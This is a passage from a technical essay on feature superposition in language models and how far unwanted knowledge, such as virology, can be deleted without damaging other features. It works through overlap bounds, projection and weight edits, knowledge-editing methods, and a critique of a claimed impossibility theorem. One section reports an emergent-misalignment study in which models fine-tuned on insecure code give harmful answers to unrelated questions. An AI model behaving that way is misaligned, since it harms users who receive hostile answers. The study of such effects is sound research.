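| 50,000 | 0.0150 | 11 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0156 | 243 | 0.0041 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0156 | 2,440 | 0.00041 |

Beyond about 50,000 features, adding more hardly raises the minimum typical overlap between two features. However, each feature's total overlap with all the others keeps growing in proportion to the number of features.

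A network could get close to the minimum total squared overlap by choosing its directions at random. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so a million of them would exceed the minimum total by only 0.4 per cent. However, the largest overlap among their half a trillion pairs would be around 0.11, seven times the Welch bound. To meet the Welch bound exactly, every pair of directions has to be at the same angle (ignoring sign). Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that this is impossible with more than m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about 8.4 million here.

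There is a well-known result that sounds as if it contradicts all this. It follows from work by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss on squeezing sets of points into fewer dimensions, and it implies that the number of nearly orthogonal directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. A simple version chooses the directions at random. The chance that two of them overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up that chance over all pairs shows that a set with no overlap above ε exists as long as

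d < e^(mε²/4)

For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, this guarantees room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. At a tolerance of 0.1 it guarantees only 28,000, so the number depends heavily on the tolerance. This is consistent with the first bound, because Johnson and Lindenstrauss's result limits each overlap, while the first bound concerns their sum. A million features can all be within a few degrees of orthogonal, and each can still have squared overlaps with the others that add up to 243.

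The minimum applies to the total overlap, so a particular feature can still have none. If the virus feature had a dimension to itself, the other 999,999 would have to fit into 4,095 dimensions, and the minimum total would rise by about 0.02 per cent. Setting aside a dimension for each of a thousand virology features would have a larger effect, raising the minimum root-mean-square overlap among all the other features from 0.0156 to 0.0179. A network could therefore keep its dangerous knowledge in separate dimensions with only a modest increase in overlap among its other features, but there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network.

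### From angles to reading errors

An overlap causes an error only when a later layer reads one feature while the other is active. Calculating errors from the angles between features therefore requires assumptions about the inputs and about how later layers read the features. Shi and colleagues work through a simple case in which the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the readout is linear. If later layers read every feature along its own direction, the mean squared error in the million-feature example is at least 243 times the variance of a feature.

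Later layers can reduce the error by reading along other directions, but in that example the best linear readout still leaves an error of about 0.996 times the variance. Ignoring the layer and guessing each feature's average gives exactly 1 times the variance. So a linear readout would recover almost nothing if the million features varied independently and densely. Superposition on this scale is useful only because features are sparse and later layers aren't linear. The two error figures don't apply to a nonlinear readout.

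The bounds also don't predict task performance. A later layer may need only a rough signal of whether a feature is present, and some of the interference may fall on features that have little effect on the answer. Each bound applies to one layer at a time and averages over all its features. The bounds establish that some directions must overlap (premise 2), but not whether the effect is large enough to matter (premise 4).

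### Are language models in this regime?

Premise 1, that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is easiest to check for tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. To predict the next token, the last step of a model compares the activation vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain more than 50,000 tokens, while Liu and colleagues report layer widths of a few thousand dimensions at most. If each token counts as a feature, the number of features, d, is clearly greater than the number of dimensions, m.

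Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether this crowding explains why wider models make better predictions. They began with a version of the toy model that had 10,240 features, some of them much more common than others. By changing a term in the training procedure that shrinks or restores the length of each vector, they could make the network store only the commonest features or nearly all of them. When it stored only the commonest, the way its loss fell with width depended on how the frequencies were distributed. When it stored nearly all of them, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of distributions, as the geometry would suggest if squared overlaps average 1/m and cause most of the error. (Very steep frequency distributions were an exception.)

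They then examined four families of open-weight language models and concluded that the models store their tokens in the second way. Across the models, the part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

The vocabulary is large enough to guarantee that the token vectors overlap, so it is more informative that the models don't ignore rarer tokens to save space. The match in how the loss falls suggests a connection to interference, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and Shi and colleagues regard the connection as still unproven. Tokens are also very different from the knowledge a developer would want to delete. The token "virus" appears in many harmless texts, and removing its vector would not remove the knowledge of how to grow a virus.

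The main evidence on features closer to concepts comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Some of the learned directions were very specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and some related to producing biological weapons. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any one token. The researchers classed a direction as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

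| Directions in the autoencoder | Share that were dead | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Anthropic has not published the model's width. But even if the layer had 20,000 dimensions, the largest autoencoder would have found more than 500 live directions per dimension.

The last column counts the live directions in each autoencoder, not the features in the model. The researchers chose the size of each autoencoder, and the number of live directions kept growing with it, so the table does not show where the features run out. The true number could be lower, because an autoencoder can split one feature into several narrower ones. It could also be higher, since Templeton and colleagues say that their set is incomplete, and all three autoencoders left some of the variation in the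 activations unexplained, up to 35 per cent. Shi and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found directions the network itself uses.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to get a count that depends less on rarely used directions. For each direction i they calculate its share p_i of all the activation in the autoencoder, added up over many inputs. They then compute the entropy of those shares and turn it back into a number of features:

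H = −(the sum, over all i, of p_i log p_i), with natural logarithms

F = e^H

F is 100 if 100 directions are equally active, but close to 1 if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons. The values calculated from autoencoders alone had a correlation of 0.94 with values taken directly from the toy models' weights. In an early layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 learned directions became active, but the measure gave a much smaller number of effective features. The paper reports both 5,600 and 10,000 for this layer, or roughly 11 and 20 per neuron, and either figure would put the layer well into superposition.

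Even so, F depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a small artificial task, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew only if training penalised activity strongly enough; otherwise it kept climbing. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values of F only between runs with the same settings, and warn against taking any single value literally. The calculation of F also leaves out the angles between the learned directions, so F reflects the number of features but not how much any two of them overlap.

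Some other networks show no superposition by the same measure. Bereska and colleagues took networks that reverse or sort short sequences and compressed them into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and fell with it until the networks stopped working. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, a condition under which the toy models didn't superpose features either. So a shortage of dimensions doesn't produce superposition by itself. Superposition seems more likely in language models, because most of a language model's knowledge is irrelevant to any given sentence.

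The strongest objection to premise 1 is still that nobody has fully counted a trained language model's features. Some features may not correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite language-model studies in which some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. The day of the week, for instance, might count as seven features or as one feature with seven values.

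I don't think the objection is enough to defend the idea that large models have room for everything. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, premise 1 holds if the model stores at least 4,097 features linearly. A model that distinguishes tens of thousands of tokens, along with people, places, grammatical roles and programming languages, very probably stores more than that. But without a count of the features, nobody can say how crowded the layer is. As the number of features rises from 50,000 to ten million, the minimum root-mean-square overlap between them rises by only about 4 per cent, but the minimum total squared overlap with the others, per feature, rises more than two-hundredfold.

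## What removing one feature does to the others

Suppose a developer wants to erase an unwanted feature from a layer by projecting out its direction w_a, which is the fixed edit from the rotation example:

h′ = h − (w_a · h) w_a

The edit did no harm there because the two features were at right angles. In a crowded layer, most features overlap with w_a, and the damage to each one depends on the size of its overlap.

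### What one projection costs

Let u be the overlap between w_a and the direction w_b of some other feature. On an input where only b is active, h is f_b w_b, and the edit turns it into f_b (w_b − u w_a). The readout of b is then

w_b · h′ = f_b (1 − u²)

so b keeps a share 1 − u² of its readout. The sign of u makes no difference. The French feature from the first example, with an overlap of 0.5, loses a quarter of its readout when someone projects out the virus feature. A feature with an overlap of 1/64, or about 0.016, loses one part in 4,096.

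An opposite pair is the worst case, since u is −1 and the second feature keeps nothing.

In the pentagon, the five features lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Projecting out the feature at 0 degrees leaves what remains of the other four on a single line, at right angles to the removed direction.

| Feature | Overlap with removed feature | Readout kept | Position on the remaining line |
|---|---|---|---|
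| 72° | 0.31 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 35% | 0.59 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 35% | −0.59 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 90% | −0.95 |

Two features keep about 90 per cent of their readout and two keep about 35 per cent. These figures understate the damage because they leave out interference between the remaining features. The features at 72 and 144 degrees now point the same way. Before the edit, an input containing only the 144-degree feature gave a readout of 1 for that feature and 0.31 for the 72-degree feature. After the edit, the readouts are 0.35 and 0.56, so a later layer would pick the wrong one.

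In general, if features b and c have overlaps u_b and u_c with the removed feature a, the edit changes the overlap between b and c from w_b · w_c to w_b · w_c − u_b u_c, which can raise or lower their interference. One small benefit to the other features is that a no longer interferes with any of them.

### The cheapest possible edit

A developer doesn't have to use this projection. In the virus and French example, the directions were (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Consider the edit

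h′ = h − (x · h) w_virus, where x = (1, −0.577)

The edit erases the virus feature completely because the inner product of x with the virus direction is 1, and it leaves the French feature unchanged because the inner product of x with the French direction is 0. So even a fixed edit did no damage here, despite the overlap of 0.5. This narrows premise 3 (that removing a feature changes the readouts of the features that overlap with it). For fixed edits, overlap forces damage only when there is no direction like x, which is orthogonal to the other features but not to the one being removed. Adding a third feature to this layer, such as "gives cooking instructions", would normally leave no such direction.

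The derivation below gives the damage that the best fixed edit does when no direction is free. It follows from the model of activations as sums of feature directions and is not a published finding. The damage to feature b is defined as the squared distance that the edit moves w_b. For an ordinary projection, this equals u², the same as the share of the readout that b loses.

1. An edit that zeroes w_a has to move w_a by exactly −w_a. Movement in any other direction does nothing to remove a, so leaving it out never increases the damage. The cheapest edit therefore has the form h′ = h − (x · h) w_a, with x · w_a = 1.
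2. This edit moves each w_b by a squared distance of (x · w_b)². Finding the best x is a least-squares problem: make the sum of (x · w_b)² over all features as small as possible while keeping x · w_a = 1.
3. The leverage score of feature a, written τ_a, is the largest value that (x · w_a)² divided by that sum can take for any x. The smallest possible sum is therefore 1/τ_a. Feature a itself contributes 1 to it, so the damage to all the other features is at least 1/τ_a − 1.
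4. The leverage scores of all d features add up to the number of dimensions that the features span, which is m if they fill the layer.
5. If the directions are evenly spread, meaning that the sum in step 2 equals d/m for every x of length one, then every leverage score is m/d. The shortest x with x · w_a = 1 is w_a itself, so ordinary projection is the best edit, and the losses of the other features add up to

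d/m − 1

The definition in step 3 and the sum in step 4 are standard, and *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) lists both among its preliminaries. *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) uses a version of the score that compares a vector only with the others. The least damage is exactly the reciprocal of this version. If a feature has a free direction, meaning its vector lies partly outside the space the others span, this version is infinite and the least damage is zero.

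The formula holds for the pentagon, where the other four features lose 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. These losses add up to 1.5, which equals d/m − 1 = 5/2 − 1. For an opposite pair the formula gives 1, meaning that removing one feature removes the other entirely.

An uneven arrangement cannot reduce the average disturbance that removing a feature causes to the others. The leverage scores still average m/d, and the average of their reciprocals is at least d/m, so the average disturbance is at least d/m − 1. Shi and colleagues note that total overlap is also smallest exactly when the features are spread evenly. An uneven layer can, however, make removing some features less disruptive than removing others. A feature with a dimension to itself has a leverage score of 1, and removing it does not disturb the other features.

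The result depends on measuring damage by squared distance. A developer who cared only about the average readout could restore it by scaling up every activation slightly after the projection. That wouldn't restore the old overlaps between the surviving features, and in the pentagon it wouldn't help a later layer distinguish the feature at 72 degrees from the one at 144.

In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, deleting one feature would reduce the readout of each of the others by about 0.02 per cent on average, if the directions are evenly spread. If the directions are random, the most affected feature would lose roughly 0.6 per cent. Deleting a single feature from such a layer would be hard to detect in the model's behaviour.

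### Deleting a whole subject

Dangerous knowledge is unlikely to be a single feature. Growing a virus, modifying it and keeping it stable are different topics, and each probably involves many features. Suppose the developer projects out K directions that together span K dimensions. With evenly spread features, the losses of all d features add up to Kd/m. The K deleted features account for K of that, which leaves K(d/m − 1) for the rest. Each remaining feature therefore loses, on average,

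K(d − m) / (m(d − K)), which is about K/m when d is much larger than m and K

For m = 4,096 this comes to 0.02 per cent for one direction, 1 per cent for 41, about 10 per cent for 400, and 24 per cent for 1,000.

The damage to other features depends on how many dimensions are removed, which may be fewer than the number of features removed. If 400 dangerous features all lay within 50 dimensions, removing them would weaken the others by only about 1.2 per cent. The toy models give mixed evidence on whether features would share dimensions in this way. Features that appeared together took up a dimension each when there was room but shared similar directions when there wasn't. Nobody has measured how many dimensions a subject like virology occupies in a large model.

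The effect of a 10 per cent average loss also depends on how it is spread among the surviving features. If the directions are random, almost every survivor loses between 8 and 12 per cent of its readout. Language models usually rescale the activation vector before each layer processes it, which would undo much of such a uniform loss. Rescaling can't undo the crowding, however. The survivors now share 3,696 dimensions, which raises the minimum root-mean-square overlap between them from 0.0156 to 0.0164, or about 5 per cent. In a layer of the same width whose 8,192 features form opposite pairs, deleting 400 features from different pairs destroys their 400 partners and leaves the other 7,392 features untouched. The average loss is only about 5 per cent, but a developer would much prefer the layer with random directions unless none of the partners mattered.

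Whether the damage is large enough to matter (premise 4) depends mostly on K and the arrangement of the features. Geometry predicts that removing a handful of features from a wide layer with diffuse overlaps will do almost no harm, while removing hundreds will slightly change nearly everything the layer stores.

### What a training step does

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights through further training, without specifying a direction to remove. Overlap between features still matters for these methods, but in a slightly different way.

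Take one linear layer with a matrix of weights M, which turns an input vector x into an output Mx. For a training example 1, let x_1 be the layer's input and g_1 the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, that is, how fast the loss changes as each output entry changes. The gradient with respect to the weights is g_1 multiplied by x_1 transposed. To make the model worse at example 1, a developer takes a small step of size η along this gradient. The output for a second example then changes by η (x_1 · x_2) g_1, and so its loss changes by approximately

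η (x_1 · x_2)(g_1 · g_2)

The first factor measures how similar the two examples' inputs to the layer are, and the second measures how similarly their losses depend on the layer's output. If either factor is zero, the step has no effect on the second example, to a first approximation. A passage on vaccine storage might produce much the same input as a passage on virus cultivation and still be unaffected by the edit if its loss depends on a different direction in the output.

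If both overlaps are 1/64 and the vectors have length one, the second example's loss changes 1/4,096 as much as the first's, which is also the fraction of the readout lost in the projection. Unlike in the projection, the signs of the overlaps matter. When the two overlaps have opposite signs, making the model worse at the first example makes it slightly better at the second. The effects of small accidental overlaps could therefore partly cancel over many training steps, while the effects of overlaps that consistently have the same sign would build up.

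For a whole network, the effect is the sum of such products over all layers and all pairs of token positions. The inputs x_1 and x_2 are full activation vectors, not single feature directions. Two English texts share many active features, so their inputs can overlap heavily even in a layer where every feature has its own dimension, which means a large product is not by itself evidence of superposition.

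### Editing one stored fact

Knowledge editing provides a case where the best weight change has an exact formula. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat one weight matrix in a language model as a lookup table. An input vector, called a key, stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the matrix turns it into a value, which carries what the model knows about that subject. To change the value for key q_e by an amount δ, the smallest possible change to the weights (the minimum-norm edit) is

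ΔM = δ q_eᵀ / ‖q_e‖²

where q_eᵀ is the key written as a row. This shifts the value for any other key q_j by δ (q_e · q_j) / ‖q_e‖². With keys of length one, the shift is simply δ multiplied by the overlap.

ROME and MEMIT use the weight change that makes the edited fact come out right while disturbing the stored values least in total squared error. This may not be the smallest change to the weights. Hu and colleagues derive the edit in full. It replaces q_e in the row by C⁻¹q_e, where C is the sum, over all stored keys, of each key times its own transpose, and adjusts the scale to match. This is the same least-squares problem as in the projection, with C⁻¹q_e in the role of x. Deleting feature a from the activations is the special case in which the keys are the feature directions and δ is −w_a. The least total damage is again the squared size of δ divided by the leverage of the edited key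 relative to the others.

A perfectly clean edit leaves every retained key's value unchanged, so each row of ΔM must be orthogonal to every retained key. If the retained keys span the whole space, the only such row is zero, and the developer can't change anything. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent retained keys are enough to cause this. If the retained keys leave even one direction free, and the edited key extends partly along it, the developer can make a clean edit along that direction. A language model's ordinary text contains far more than 4,096 different inputs, so there is probably no completely free direction. There may still be directions along which the retained keys barely extend, and some deletion methods look for those.

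Hu and colleagues found that the damage can be uneven. They calculated the shift coefficient p for every pair of 128 facts, in models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models generally had coefficients closer to zero, but a few pairs stayed near 1 in models of different sizes and designs. In the first layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the coefficient was 1.00 between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. If a developer edited that layer to make Mayakovsky a native French speaker, the model would also give French as Bukovsky's native language.

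Those pairs look more like one shared representation than two facts stored close together for lack of room. The overlap between facts also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the raw activations of the two Llama-3 models, Hu and colleagues found no tendency for facts to be at right angles. The tendency appeared only after they rescaled the space using C, as the least-squares edit does implicitly. The minimum-norm edit would have spread much further to other facts.

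### A claimed impossibility theorem

Guo (2026) tries to turn this reasoning into a general limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. The "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility" is the claim that if a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, no edit can change one stored feature exactly and leave the others alone. The proof doesn't establish this, but if the claim held, it would be close to the strong claim about surgical deletion, at least for edits to a weight matrix.

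In the notation used here, the theorem assumes that no two feature directions overlap by more than c/√m, and that each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to at most c²d/m. For Llama-2 7B, Guo puts c at about 1.10. The conclusion is that any edit which changes one feature's value by exactly δ shifts the values of the other features by an average of at least

(c/√m) ‖δ‖ (1 − m/d)

The proof begins with the minimum-norm edit, which shifts every other feature in proportion to its overlap with the removed one. To cancel those shifts without undoing the edit, a correction must meet d − 1 conditions in each row of the matrix, but has only m − 1 free numbers per row. Guo therefore concludes that d − m of the features must keep the full shift.

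The theorem is false as stated because its assumption limits how large overlaps can be but not how small, and a lower bound on damage requires a minimum overlap. A counterexample is a layer with 4,097 dimensions, one of which is used only by the virus feature. The other 4,096 dimensions hold two sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions, arranged so that each direction in one set has an overlap of 1/64, positive or negative, with every direction in the other (a standard construction achieves this). The layer then holds 8,193 features, about twice its number of dimensions, and meets both conditions of the assumption with Guo's value of c, yet an edit along the virus dimension changes no other feature.

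The counting argument also doesn't support the proof's claim that d − m features keep their full shift and the others keep none. Even with more conditions than free numbers, an exact solution can exist if the conditions are compatible, as they are in this example. When no exact solution exists, the best correction generally spreads the error over all the features.

The leverage argument supports a weaker version of the claim. Averaged over all the features a developer could edit, the total squared shift in the other features is at least ‖δ‖² (d/m − 1). With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B, 4,096 dimensions and about 2.1 features per dimension, this minimum is a root-mean-square shift of about 1.1 per cent of the size of the edit. Guo's formula gives 0.9 per cent, which is about right. But the corrected result applies to the average feature, and the particular features a developer wants to delete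 might be exceptions.

Guo also derives a budget for how many edits a model can take before the accumulated shift exceeds a tolerance τ:

number of edits = τ√m / (c η (1 − m/d))

where η is the average size of an edit. With η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, this comes to about 13 for Llama-2 7B. The formula adds up the shifts as though they all pointed the same way. Yet the proof treats the edits as independent, in which case the variance of the total grows with the number of edits and its typical size grows only with the square root. Using the proof's own variance, the total would reach the tolerance after about 85 edits, and the budget would grow in proportion to m instead of √m.

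Guo's experiments support the predicted budget better than the proof does. The observed limits were about 5 edits for GPT-2 Small and 13 for Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 7B is more than five times as wide, so the growth is closer to √m than to m. The comparison is not fully independent, though, because Guo chose the tolerance τ to match the point where performance on trivia questions visibly declines, and checked the prediction with the same kind of test. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the predicted budget from 6 to 19 edits. The thesis is also inconsistent about MEMIT. According to the text, the model retained more than 90 per cent of unrelated facts until about 25 edits, but the results show 90.4 per cent after 15 edits and 83.7 per cent after 25.

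The word "generalisation" in the theorem's name is also misleading. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it in the usual sense, that the model can apply the new fact to unfamiliar tasks. Guo requires only that the edit work for a single key, which would count as efficacy in that paper's terms. If the impossibility proof had succeeded, this weak requirement would have made it more impressive.

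More recent methods also cast doubt on a fixed limit of a dozen or so edits. *KLOD* (2026) tested an editing method with 3,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. The method scored 99.70 for successful edits and 44.75 for leaving unrelated knowledge intact, while two rival methods scored below 2 on the latter. These scores aren't comparable with Guo's tolerance, and 44.75 is far from a clean edit. The improvement also made the new facts generalise less well. But since the damage varies this much between methods, the width of the layer alone doesn't determine it.

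### Fine-tuning that spreads to nearby features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, apply similar reasoning to training that strengthens a feature. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their explanation is that training pushes activations along the direction of the insecure-code feature, by some amount α. The readout of any other feature j then changes by

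α (w_j · w_insecure)

Strengthening the feature for insecure code also strengthens features that point in a similar direction, some of which may be harmful. This effect is called gradient spillover. The same formula describes unlearning when α is negative, so suppressing a dangerous feature would also weaken features that point in a similar direction.

The derivation contains only one of the two overlaps in the rule for training steps. It starts from a change in the activations, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and a weight change affects a new input only to the extent that the input overlaps with the training inputs. So the derivation doesn't explain why training on code should affect the answer to a question such as "What is your wish?", one of the eight test questions.

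To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 learned directions most closely associated with each of three kinds of text: insecure code, secure code and toxic language. They measured how close the code directions were to the toxic ones by averaging the highest overlaps between the groups. They also counted the misaligned answers the models gave after fine-tuning on each kind of code. None of the models gave any before fine-tuning.

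| Model | Overlap with toxic: secure code | Overlap with toxic: insecure code | Misaligned answers: secure code | Misaligned answers: insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the insecure-code directions were closer to the toxic ones, and insecure code produced more misaligned answers. Within the Gemma family, models with higher overlap also gave more misaligned answers. The pattern doesn't hold across families, since Llama had by far the highest overlap but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Overlap also doesn't explain why secure code produced 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model but none in the largest, when the overlaps were almost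 the same.

The overlap of 0.2 between the insecure-code and toxic directions is also much larger than a lack of room would produce. Random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.05, and the secure-code directions are close to that. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the larger overlap arises because insecure code and hostile language often appear together in online forums. Another possibility is that the directions partly represent the same thing.

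In a more practical test, Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic directions, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, so closeness to the toxic directions does help identify harmful training data. Having another language model pick out the harmful examples worked nearly as well, leaving 59. The filter would work whether the closeness came from crowding, from appearing together in the training data or from shared meaning. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and they have not yet moved the directions apart to see whether the misalignment goes away.

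## What sparsity protects and what it does not

Language models work well even though their features overlap, and the usual explanation is sparsity. A feature such as "mentions a virus" is active on few inputs, so it is seldom active at the same time as any particular other feature. When it is, the interference is often weak enough for a nonlinear step such as a ReLU to filter out. Elhage and colleagues give both reasons why superposition can do little harm to a network's performance.

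The same facts are a good reply to the argument from superposition. The virus feature is already off on almost every harmless input, and the network works without it. Removing the feature changes the network's behavior only on the few inputs where it would have been on, which is where the developer wants a change. The other features even benefit slightly, because it no longer interferes with them. Deleting one feature should therefore do almost no harm, however many features share the layer.

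This reply is largely right about edits that act only when the virus feature is active. But a fixed edit acts on every input.

### Why interference is usually harmless

Shi and colleagues analyze a simple version of the opposite pair, in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p. The layer stores h = f_1 − f_2, and the next layer reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is active. Each feature therefore has a mean squared error of p². If the dimension stored only the first feature and the second was always read as 0, the second feature's error would be p. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, sharing the dimension reduces the second feature's error from one in a thousand to one in a million.

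Sparsity allows accurate readout only with the ReLU. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because the second feature disturbs the first one's readout even when the first is inactive. The ReLU readout explains 99.9 per cent when p is 1/1,000.

For larger layers, Elhage and colleagues sort the loss by how many features are active:

loss = (1 − p)^d L_0 + p(1 − p)^(d−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(d−2) L_2 + …

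Here L_j is the total loss over all combinations of exactly j active features. If p is small enough, the first two terms dominate, and negative interference adds nothing to them because the ReLU removes it.

A language model is not in that regime. Each direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet was rarely active, but up to about 300 were active on an average token. The p² calculation can still apply if each feature overlaps with only a few others. In a pentagon, for instance, when one feature is active, the chance that any of the other four is also active is about 4p. But if a feature overlaps slightly with every other feature in the layer, it receives some interference on every input, and the total stays low because the overlaps are small and partly cancel.

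Overlap between features also seems to reduce a network's performance. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Kong and colleagues found that reducing interference between features improved performance at the same number of parameters.

### How many features can be active at once

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. A layer in superposition poses the same problem, with the m entries of its activation vector as the measurements. One method, basis pursuit, considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable feature directions (random ones will do), it recovers every combination of up to k active features exactly, provided that m is at least some constant times

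k log(d/k)

With a million features, 300 of them active, this expression is about 2,400. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions is at least in the right range.

Basis pursuit requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, though, and a neuron in the next layer only computes one fixed linear readout followed by a simple nonlinearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for every feature to have a fixed linear readout that is accurate to within ε, whichever k features are active. Apart from constants that depend on ε, a width of k² log d is enough, and no layer can manage with less than

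(k²/log k) log(d/k)

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit but roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear readout.

If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features with values between −1 and 1 produce at most ε of interference. Random directions for d features meet that condition once the width is around (k/ε)² log d.

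The lower bound is harder to prove because a feature's readout direction can differ from the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues consider the table of inner products between every readout direction and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table has a large off-diagonal entry if m is too small. They apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features to show that at least one readout picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these shift the readout with the same sign, so an input with exactly k of them active gives an error above ε.

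Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much. Both preserve the order of the readouts, so if a neuron's output can distinguish inputs that have a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the original linear readout could too. Shi and colleagues note, however, that the lower bound applies only when k grows no faster than the logarithm of d, and that it concerns the worst combination of features, not the average one.

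Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows how much this matters. Fix any set of k active features and choose the directions at random. With no other noise, all d readouts are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For a typical combination of k active features, the number of dimensions needed for accurate readout grows in proportion to k, not k². With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, up to 26 features can be active at once. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for every combination is much harder. A typical readout's largest overlaps with a million random directions are around 0.07, so eight badly chosen features could cause an error of more than 0.5.

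These results strengthen the reply based on sparsity, because a layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions and still give later layers usable readouts. But the results describe an intact layer, and an edit changes the activation vector before later layers use it.

### Fixed and conditional edits

In the earlier example of the opposite pair, projecting out the first feature also erases the second. This raises the second feature's error from p² to p, a thousandfold increase if p is 1/1,000. The damage occurs whenever the second feature is active, even if the first is not, so it does not matter that the two are almost never active together.

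In any layer, projecting out feature a removes a share u² of feature b's readout, where u is their overlap, regardless of how often either feature is active. Only a small overlap protects b. In a wide layer with evenly spread overlaps, b is well protected when one feature is removed but much less so when 400 are.

A conditional edit first estimates how active the unwanted feature is:

h′ = h − g(h) w_a

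Here g(h) estimates f_a and should be zero when the feature is absent. A simple choice is g(h) = ReLU(w_a · h). In the opposite pair, an input with only the second feature active has h = −1, so the estimate is 0 and the edit changes nothing. The second feature's error stays at p², so here sparsity does protect it.

### Three features in a plane

A layer with two dimensions and three features shows what each edit gains and loses. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart, with "mentions a virus" along (1, 0), "is written in French" along (−0.5, 0.866) and "gives cooking instructions" along (−0.5, −0.866). Every pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table gives the activation vector for four texts before and after each edit, and the vector that deleting only the virus feature would leave.

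| Text | Before | Clean deletion | Fixed edit | Conditional edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paper on viruses | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French poem | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) | (0, 0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| French soup recipe | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| French article on influenza | (0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) | (0, 0.866) | (0, 0.866) |

The fixed edit reduces the poem's French readout to 75 per cent of its original value. It wipes out both the French and cooking features of the soup recipe, because their directions add up to a vector that points exactly away from the virus direction. The edited recipe then looks like an empty text. The conditional edit changes neither the poem nor the recipe, because the virus readout is negative in both cases and the estimate is 0.

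The conditional edit can leave part of its target behind, as it does on the influenza article. The French feature interferes with the virus readout, lowering it from 1 to 0.5, so the edit subtracts only half of the virus feature. A developer might not notice, because the virus readout is 0 after the edit. But the remaining half still distinguishes the article from the poem, and a later layer could use it. The fixed edit gives the two texts identical vectors, so that information is gone. It erases the target reliably but damages other features, which the conditional edit spares.

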